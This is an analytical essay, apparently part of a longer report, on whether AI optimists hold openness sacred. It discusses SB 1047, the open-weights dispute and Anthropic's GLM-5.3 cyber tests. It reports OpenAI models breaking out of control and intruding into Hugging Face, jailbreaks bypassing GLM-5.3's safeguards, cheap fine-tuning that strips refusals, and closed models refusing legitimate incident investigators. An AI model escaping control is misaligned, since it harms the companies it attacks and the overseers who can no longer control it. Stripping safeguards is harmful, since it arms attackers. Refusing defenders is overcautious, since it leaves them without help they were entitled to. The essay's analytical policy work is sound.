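If optimists hold progress or openness sacred, they should be angry at anyone who proposes giving some of it up for safety, even if the proposal is sincere. If they instead suspect that a company wants rules that would shut out its competitors, their anger is like anger at a cheat, and proof of the company's good faith should calm them.

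### The manifesto's list of enemies

Andreessen titled one section of his 2023 manifesto "The Enemy". He writes that a "mass demoralization campaign" has targeted technology and life for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". His other enemies include bureaucracy, monopolies and unaccountable experts. He calls the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe, "deeply immoral". He describes deceleration as a wish for "more suffering and death".

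Andreessen also writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and he partly keeps to this. He attacks no living opponent by name, promises to explain to people with these ideas that the future is bright, and invites everyone to join him, which suggests he doesn't want his opponents shunned. But he is plainly contemptuous of them. He says they suffer from "ressentiment", a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage that gives them mistaken values. This lets him avoid answering their arguments. His claim that preventing life-saving AI is "a form of murder" is also hard to reconcile with saying his enemies aren't bad people, since it implies that some people are murderers.

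Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* suggests a milder interpretation. It takes Andreessen's quotation marks around terms like "tech ethics" to mean that companies and governments have taken good ideas too far. It also points out that his firm has a written code of ethics and that he sits on the board of Meta, which employs many people to work on trust and safety. The manifesto therefore has the contempt and some of the harsh judgement of moral outrage, but it doesn't call for punishment. Its anger is mostly at proposals to slow technology down, as one would expect if progress were sacred, though Andreessen also lists regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage, among his enemies.

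### "Doomer" and "decel"

Accelerationists call people who want to slow AI "decels", short for decelerationists, and people who fear a catastrophe "doomers". They use the two labels to make different accusations, and "doomer" is used to mock a forecast. In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that strong competition between AI models was good news "that the Doomers did not expect" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2025). He was treating his opponents as people who had made a bad prediction.

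"Decel" describes people by what they would give up, so it works as an accusation even if their forecast is right. It can also be applied to people who have proposed no slowdown. In *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, a 404 Media writer professes a love of hammers, indoor plumbing and technology in general, but expects to be called a decel anyway.

Neither label is strong evidence of moral outrage, because most political movements have rude names for their opponents. Strikers who call a colleague a "scab" may refuse to speak to him for years. "Decel" would be better evidence if accelerationists also shunned the people they call decels, for instance by refusing to hire them or do business with them.

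### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against their models causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, after investors and company founders campaigned against it for months.

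Early versions of the bill threatened criminal penalties only for lying under oath in the safety paperwork, but some of the campaigners warned that it would send start-up founders to jail. Other opponents argued politely. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, treated the bill's supporters as mistaken, calling it well-meaning but warning that it would harm university research, small companies and open-source development. Opponents also attacked the motives of Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Hendrycks had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety, and critics said the law would bring it customers. He then announced that he was giving up his stake.

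In August lawmakers removed the criminal penalty, dropped a proposed state agency and gave more protection to small companies that modify other people's models. Andreessen Horowitz and many others still opposed the bill. In the organ market research, continued opposition after such concessions was a sign of a sacred value. It is weaker evidence here because the amended bill could still hold developers responsible for some harm that other people caused with their open models, which had been one of the opponents' main complaints.

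The campaign exaggerated the danger to founders and questioned its opponents' honesty, as hard-fought lobbying campaigns often do. Its main arguments were about the harm the bill would do to start-ups and open models, which an opponent could weigh against safety. A person can be furious about such harm without thinking it wrong to discuss the trade-off.

### Anthropic's refusal to sign

Anthropic's experience in July 2026 looks more like the punishment of a bystander. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among the first to sign the open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed within three days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that makes open models, posted that the companies missing from the letter were more interesting than those on it. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's people "won't stop until they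 kneecap open source" and told the industry to "watch these guys like a hawk".

This was social pressure to join a public declaration, and it included a call for the rest of the industry to treat one company with suspicion. But the critics mostly accused Anthropic of greed. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, thought it held back because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, so his anger began before its silence over the letter. A week before the letter, he blamed calls for AI controls on "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

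The suspicion had some basis. The Next Web points out that the White House had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's model Fable, so Anthropic had a commercial grievance against open models. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the company protested that other companies' models could do the same things. The letter's signatories were now making a similar argument about open weights. Anthropic could reply that selling access to a model it controls is different from publishing one permanently, but The Next Web found this position "extremely convenient" as well as coherent.

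In the statement Dario Amodei published on 27 July, Anthropic denied ever calling for a ban on open weights. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". He also disputed the letter's claim that open weights help defenders more than attackers. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), the most common word in the responses was "reasonable", even from many people who disagreed with him. If openness had been sacred to them, his doubts about it should have made them angrier. Some critics remained angry. Harrison Kinsley accused Amodei of ignoring the danger of a few "philosopher kings" deciding who may have intelligence, which is a charge of arrogance but also a claim about who would hold power.

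*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports a sharper exchange in August. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker claimed Amodei had predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Sacks called the supposed vision "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

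If Sacks had objected only to regulatory capture, this answer should have helped, but he moved on to other objections. He said any AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and would handicap the United States against China. Perhaps he didn't believe Amodei, or perhaps the suspected motive had never been his main reason. But the new objections are practical. Sacks also said that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to spread widely, while he himself thinks it is too powerful to concentrate. On that account, they disagree about which danger is worse, and they could do so without either being wicked.

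Some of the anger at Anthropic that week was about its limits on military use of its models, not about openness. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, saying that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter". His remark would be misleading as evidence about open-source advocates.

### The replies to "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, the day after Amodei's post, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" that progress. According to Willison, 1,324 people had signed by 2 August. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

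The signers asked for a brake, without asking anyone to use it yet. The replies are therefore a good test of moral outrage, because people who hold a value sacred condemn others for merely considering trading it for something else. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who supports the statement, complains that many people cry "international tyranny" at the thought of even laying the groundwork. That would be a typical reaction to a taboo trade-off, though the description comes from an opponent of the people it describes.

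The replies that The AI Daily Brief quotes are mostly different. The most common complaint was that the signers could slow down themselves. The investor Steven Sinofsky mocked them with the line "Please government, stop the very work I am doing" and told them to quit and find work they considered moral. Samira Khan, who works at Google DeepMind, thought they wanted to feel morally superior. These are harsh judgements of character, and Sinofsky's advice sounds like a wish to be rid of the signers. But he accuses them of hypocrisy, a charge that doesn't imply their cause is bad. Someone who held progress sacred would be angrier at researchers who really did stop than at researchers who called for a slowdown and kept working.

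Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it "outrageous" that OpenAI and Anthropic had asked government to press for limits on everyone else. He wrote that the companies were free to cut back their own work as much as they liked, though this would be a great loss for America. He predicted that a global agreement would restrain America but not China. The value he seems to protect most fiercely is freedom from state control, as it was for the libertarian students in Tetlock's first experiment. But he also gives reasons that evidence could undermine. His prediction would be weaker, for example, if China accepted a treaty with inspections.

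Suhail Doshi, the founder of the software company Mixpanel, also saw regulatory capture. He thought that a company that builds an AI that hacks people should face regulation but its competitors should not, so he accepts that safety can sometimes limit progress. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, about half of the early signers worked at Anthropic, which may have encouraged the suspicion that the statement served one company. By the same count, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's employees and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed, so the statement also had support among employees of Anthropic's competitors.

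One signer, an OpenAI employee who posts as "viemccoy", expected accelerationists to disapprove. The employee assured "my accelerationist followers" of continued support for "eliminating death and disease" and promised to oppose a permanent pause. This resembles moral cleansing, but it could just as well be a polite explanation to readers likely to misunderstand.

Some optimists discuss slowing down without anger. In September Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown at a conference in San Francisco, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) defends pacing under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This makes slowing down a routine trade-off of some speed now for more speed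 later.

### How typical are the angry posts?

Angry posts are easier to find and quote than calm ones, so a collection of them can't show how many optimists are angry. The largest collection so far, in Johnston's (2026) *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, has this problem. It contains more than 10,000 posts attacking people who warn about AI, sorted into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people worried about AI, a "doomer cult". Another linked AI safety to the "woke left". A third was the much milder claim that existing liability law could do the job of regulation. All nine became much more common immediately after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a warning that millions of people read.

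Johnston, who sides with the people under attack, found the posts by searching for keywords, then identified dozens of accounts that promoted the story. This method was bound to find hostility and cannot show what share of optimists took part. His explanation also weakens the case for the sacred-value reading. He traces much of the activity to accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House and political groups that oppose regulation. If he is right, some of the anger was campaigning, and professional campaigners can write outraged posts without feeling outraged. But he also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, who are more likely to have meant it.

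Readers also tend to see more outrage online than there is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady and colleagues (2023) contacted Twitter users shortly after they posted political messages and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the messages and judged the writers to be more outraged than they had said they were. The gap was wider among people who relied more on social media to learn about politics. The study was not about AI, and writers may understate their own anger, but anyone who judges accelerationists by their posts is likely to make the same mistake.

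Punishment is clearer evidence of moral outrage than tone. By October 2025, Sacks had attacked Anthropic, and OpenAI had sent legal demands for documents to several non-profit groups that had criticised it. Many leaders of AI safety groups would then speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Their fear is evidence of a hostile climate, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted to punish them for violating a sacred value. Companies in a lawsuit often demand documents, and officials often hit back at critics of their policies.

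### The same anger at optimists

Optimists receive much the same treatment. In June 2026 John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, published a New York Times essay titled *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* finds "inflated egos, and greed" behind effective accelerationism and calls Andreessen a shallow thinker. It is just as scathing about effective altruists, so its contempt does not come from loyalty to the AI risk camp. 404 Media argues that Andreessen wants to leave decisions about technology to markets because venture capitalists like him stand to gain.

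Some people who are not AI optimists also distrust Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and wants regulation. But Karpf doesn't trust Amodei to design it, partly because Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks is also suspicious of Amodei but wants the opposite policies. Karpf's distrust cannot come from treating progress as sacred, and Sacks's need not either.

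The AI risk camp also criticises allies who don't go far enough. Nate Soares, who believes superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause, in remarks that thezvi reproduces. He answered its opening words about realising AI's potential with "Bullshit" and accused the signers of softening the truth. But he welcomed their admission that society may need to buy time, and called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024".

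## Do optimists change their minds when evidence of risk arrives?

Someone who holds a value sacred should be hard to persuade with evidence about consequences, because the value never depended on them. But a person who reasons well can seem just as hard to persuade if they started with a different estimate of the danger.

### How far should one piece of evidence move anyone?

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that publishing a certain model's weights will lead to a major cyberattack within a year, and Ben thinks the chance is 50 per cent. A laboratory then publishes a test result that is five times as probable if the attack is coming as if it is not. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, each of them multiplies their odds by this likelihood ratio of 5. Ana's odds of 1 to 99 become 5 to 99, which is 5 chances in 104, or 4.8 per cent. Ben's even odds become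 5 to 1, or 83 per cent.

Ana and Ben both updated properly, yet their estimates are now 78 percentage points apart, up from 49. Ana has raised hers almost fivefold, though Ben may still think her stubborn. More evidence of the same strength should bring them together, as long as each result is independent, so three blog posts about one test would count as a single result.

| Independent results so far | Ana believes | Ben believes |
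|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 99.2% |

People can also reasonably disagree about the likelihood ratio. Ana may suspect that the laboratory profits from alarm. If she thinks it would publish a frightening result 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, the ratio falls to 1.5, and her estimate of the danger rises only from 1 to 1.5 per cent. Her reasoning is sound as long as she is equally sceptical of reassuring results from companies that sell chips.

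Low starting estimates of risk and distrust of sources therefore explain much of what looks like closed-mindedness, but they don't explain why someone would count every possible outcome in favour of their view or rewrite a prediction after it has failed.

### Marginal risk, and how it can move

Disputes about open weights often turn on what to compare a release with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed an answer in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which gave the term "marginal risk" its place in the debate. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or with older tools such as web search. If criminals steal $100 million a year through email fraud, and would steal $110 million with help from a new open model, the marginal risk is $10 million. Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps:

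1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how much harm those people do already, without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences cope with it.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the harm that gets through.
5. Ask how easily people could strengthen their defences against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

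They then applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse. For several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, the research was too thin to tell how large the marginal risk was. This lack of good measurements isn't evidence that the risk was small.

It is hard to object to marginal risk as a demand for a fair baseline. A tester who shows that an open model gives instructions for making a poison has shown very little if a library book contains them too. A company also can't prevent much harm by withholding a model when an equally good one is already online.

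A test that measures only the risk a new release adds can miss growing harm if its baseline includes the previous open release. Suppose email fraudsters steal $100 million a year, and each new model lets them steal 10 per cent more than the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that their release adds only a tenth to an existing problem. After ten releases, the fraudsters steal $259 million a year, although every developer passed the test.

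The real baseline moved quickly in 2026. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI hacking. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that nobody could keep such abilities from malicious users any longer. GLM-5.2 was then the best open model at hacking. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3 was better, and in August Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released GLM-5.3. By autumn a new model could be far more dangerous than anything available in May and still add little risk beyond that of models anyone could already download.

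The right baseline for measuring marginal risk depends on who is deciding. A single company should count the models already online, because it cannot recall them. A government considering a rule for every developer should compare a world with the rule to a world without it, so that it can't excuse each release by pointing to the others. But a government can't bind foreign companies, so its baseline should include models released abroad unless other countries agree to the same rule. People who want to use marginal risk honestly could fix a baseline and a date before the next model comes out. Otherwise, those who demand proof of added harm can keep asking for a newer comparison each time someone provides that proof.

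### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, twenty weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

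Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that the model significantly increased the abilities available to malicious users. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the main numbers. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known bug in the Chrome browser's code into a complete attack, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. On 100 harder tasks with open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target 4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. A few successes in a hundred tasks is weak evidence for that, although the ExploitBench result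 also supports it.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards, the training or filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while none of those techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. This is good evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak, but it is less informative about whether determined attackers with better techniques could get past Claude's.

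Stronger safeguards might not have lasted, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and this can remove its refusals. According to Vonk, doing so for GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200. Developers are trying to build open models that resist such tampering, or to leave dangerous material out of the training data. But no existing method withstood every attack in a recent preprint, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

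The evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic alone, though a sceptic has reason to discount its report because it competes with open models. CAISI had published an assessment twelve days earlier, and Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had announced in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese developer, an American agency and an American rival all rated the model highly, although they have different reasons to exaggerate.

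Two governments had already measured how far open models trailed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, run before GLM-5.3 came out. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, including Opus 4.6. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart CAISI, also put it level with Opus 4.6. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten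 months.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeded there might not succeed against a well-protected company. But AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with the closed model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same leap that Mythos Preview had made in April, and GLM-5.3 made it within weeks.

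This evidence should shift Ana's view a good deal on whether open models can carry out serious attacks, but less on whether they will cause a disaster, because none of these tests measured actual harm.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared the July 2026 letter, commenting that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". In Anthropic's reply, Amodei disputed the letter's claim that open models favour defenders, using biology as his main example. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a virus that starts a pandemic, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

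Software is more favourable to defenders, because a company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of machines. If a defender's AI finds a bug before an attacker's does, the attacker may never get to use it. But many organisations install fixes late, and an attacker who reads the fix learns where the bug was. Finding the bug is then no longer the hard part, and a better model that everyone can use helps attackers more than defenders until the slowest organisations have installed the fix.

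Attackers can also use AI to make many more attempts. In an op-ed described by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn argues that the deeper threat is that layered defences fail against attackers who adapt and work on a large scale. For example, if a system has four independent layers and each stops 90 per cent of attacks, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. A person who tries ten times has about a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while a machine that tries 10,000 times has about a 63 per cent chance.

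Supporters of open models have answers to this. Some experts cited by Newsroom America compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The comparison works for the software that AI attacks but less well for the AI itself, because a criminal who has downloaded a model won't install an update that makes it refuse harmful requests. A better reply, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to supporters, is that criminals will get open models whatever the law says, so honest people should have them too. Nathan Lambert, who writes about and supports open models, adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors who used Firefox, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit it.

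People can reasonably disagree about whether open models add risk, because the answer probably differs between biology and software and nobody has measured it well in either. Amodei treats the question as unsettled and wants to settle it with the mandatory safety tests he proposes. He accepts that the tests would have to be global and include China, and he mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that may make open models safer. He doesn't say which test results would satisfy him. The signatories were more confident than the evidence allowed, but that is common in open letters and doesn't by itself show that they would resist contrary findings.

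Vonk responded well to the GLM-5.3 report. He often argues for running models on one's own machine, because nobody can take such a model away, reprice it or quietly change it. He writes that Anthropic's news is about the same property seen "from the other side". He now had to consider such a model in the hands of criminals, and he reported the figures without disparaging the company that produced them.

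### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Open-source leaders had to interpret a real attack in July 2026, when AI agents broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had gone out of control and broken in.

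Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) emphasised a difficulty in the company's investigation. Staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker and first sent them to leading closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the stolen passwords or other sensitive data had to leave the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the companies concerned.

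Hugging Face's account of the attack was careful. The company had a commercial interest in blaming closed models, but it acknowledged that the attacker might have used an unrestricted open one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, was bolder after OpenAI admitted responsibility. He predicted a huge market for AI cybersecurity in which "probably open models will be kings", according to The Next Web. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he also asked OpenAI for the full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Security researchers would want both, whatever they thought of open weights.

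The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident supports the open side by showing that closed models can get out of control while their developer still holds the weights, and that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse their requests. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, noted the irony that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese open model had helped with the defence.

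The Hugging Face incident gives much weaker support for the open release of every model. The company managed with GLM-5.2, which trailed the best closed models by months, so a rule that held back only the most dangerous models would have left its investigators just as well off. Closed companies could also give verified investigators a version that doesn't refuse, although the investigators would then have to send sensitive data outside. The incident also points to a risk of open release. If closed models could break into a well-run company in July, and open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, then anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability by early 2027. Delangue's remark mentions the good news for open models but not this risk. One remark about a market doesn't show that he ignored it, but an optimist who drew only the favourable lesson would be responding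 to only half of the evidence.

### Who changed course?

Z.ai is the clearest recent case of an open developer changing its plans because of risk. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to complete security checks and strengthen the safeguards, and that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. In the announcement, quoted by TraeAI, it acknowledged "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same skills can be used for attack and defence. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

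Z.ai delayed the weights by eleven days and published them three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That gave defenders little time to repair anything, and Anthropic's tests a month later suggest that the work on safeguards achieved little. A delay may also have commercial uses. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised the weights by 4 November, Florian Brand, on the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), described the wait as a period of exclusive access, which he said was increasingly common. Z.ai gave a safety reason and had a model that justified it, so it probably did respond to the evidence, though it gave up little by doing so.

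OpenAI has twice held back weights and then released them after looking for evidence of harm. In February 2019 it published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In July 2025 it postponed its open models, gpt-oss, for more safety tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment, in which researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking, to imitate an attacker with the weights. The resulting model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Compared with other open models, it might slightly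 increase what people could do in biology. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August.

OpenAI's test is a good example of weighing the risks, since it could have stopped the release. It also shows how judging releases by their marginal risk can let total risk rise over time, because part of the reassurance came from open models that other companies had already published. The comparison with o3 is more reassuring, since that standard does not rise each time a competitor releases a model.

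OpenAI's behaviour in July 2026 is less instructive. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as allies on the issue, and within five days OpenAI had signed the letter defending open weights. No new evidence about risk had appeared in that time, but the industry had begun a public campaign against a ban. OpenAI may not have changed its mind at all, since a company can consistently want closer scrutiny of open models and oppose banning them. Meta has moved back and forth on open release, and it has similarly had business reasons as well as safety reasons each time.

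Members of the AI risk camp have moved towards openness too. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to share its work openly. At the time he expected powerful AI to consist of clever algorithms, so anyone who obtained them could build on them as well as the best laboratory could. But training turned out to take enormous computing power, and he is now neutral because he thinks people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. Z.ai is a large company with hardware that a lone criminal lacks, but the gap between using a model and improving it may be narrower than Alexander supposes.

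### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

Lambert made the boldest claim on the optimists' side and then examined it in public. In early autumn 2026 he wrote that if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more cyberattacks, but that the leak would have accelerated existing dangers rather than created a new kind. As evidence he pointed to GLM-5.3, which had been available for over a month without much visible effect. He said the people who warned about open weights had made a testable prediction, and he expected it to prove false.

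A month without a disaster is weak evidence that an open model is harmless. Suppose Ben thinks the model is 50 per cent likely to be dangerous. He also thinks a dangerous model would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster in its first month, and a harmless one almost none. If the month passes without a disaster, the likelihood ratio is 0.7, and his estimate should fall from 50 to 41 per cent. It would take several more such months to bring him near Ana's estimate.

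In October, researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities in widely used software that people called the month "Black October", and thieves were suspected of taking billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely still believed what he had written, but he was nervous about it and noted that he is not an expert on cybersecurity. He conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for a period that would be expensive and turbulent, and he gave more credit to the people in the AI risk camp who had predicted instability instead of catastrophe.

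Parts of his review look like resistance to changing his mind. He had first cited the lack of visible harm as evidence for his view. When the Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, he took this as a sign that "the system" was working. If he counts both calm and strain as support, neither tests his view much. He also explained what he had meant by "fine" only after October, which makes the claim easier to defend.

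Other evidence suggests that Lambert was willing to change his mind. He published his doubts under a title that invited readers to say yes, quoted his earlier claim in full, and distinguished between companies having to work much harder on security and public infrastructure "actually going down". Because he had put that distinction in writing, he would have to admit he was wrong if infrastructure did go down. A few days earlier, he and Brand had also asked on their podcast what would change their minds, a question people seldom ask about their own sacred values.

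The warnings he was answering had the same faults. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". By the end of October, an open model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks had been online for two months, and the damage so far was serious but fell short of that. Anthropic itself warned that the fallout "could be severe", which almost no later event could contradict. Wiblin's warning was more useful because it was easier to prove wrong, so both sides could check it. The evidence from October doesn't settle who was right. A surge in disclosed vulnerabilities may come from defenders using AI to find and repair them, and many of the thefts may have had nothing to do with open models.

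## What do surveys and experiments show about moral conviction for and against AI?

Lambert's review of his own prediction shows how one optimist handled awkward evidence, but not how many people on either side would keep their view of AI whatever the evidence. Psychologists have asked large samples of the public about this, though they have mostly studied opposition to AI.

### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

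*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, reports four studies of moral reactions to AI. The first measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were at least as moralised as those about vaccines and genetically modified food. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But the measure doesn't show which side was moralising, because journalists can use moral language to praise a technology as well as condemn it.

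The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent of people opposed it outright. Most of these opponents gave absolute answers on three tests. They said that they would oppose the use whatever its benefits (consequence insensitivity), that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong even in a place where everybody accepted it.

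Even when most opponents of an AI use are absolute, they may be a small share of the public. A bare majority of opponents is about 3 per cent of the public if 6 per cent oppose the use, and about 22 per cent if 44 per cent do. Whether most opponents are absolute also depends on the use. In an early version of the preprint, most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but this was not true of opponents of chatbots.

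People's answers about the different uses were also correlated. A statistical model with a single underlying attitude fit the answers better than one with a separate attitude to each use. The researchers infer that people have a general moral feeling about AI and find reasons for it afterwards, and they point out that the people with moral objections mostly gave practical reasons. That is plausible, but one practical worry could produce the same pattern. For example, a person who thinks AI companies are dishonest has a reason to object to their art generators, chatbots and legal tools alike. Answers to a series of similarly worded questions also tend to be correlated, whatever the subject.

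The fourth study is the most persuasive because it measured behaviour. The researchers contacted earlier participants again, some after 75 days and some after 573, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42 per cent less. Survey answers therefore predicted people's willingness to give up a benefit, in some cases more than a year later. The benefit was small, though, and some people may have avoided AI because they didn't trust it to grade well.

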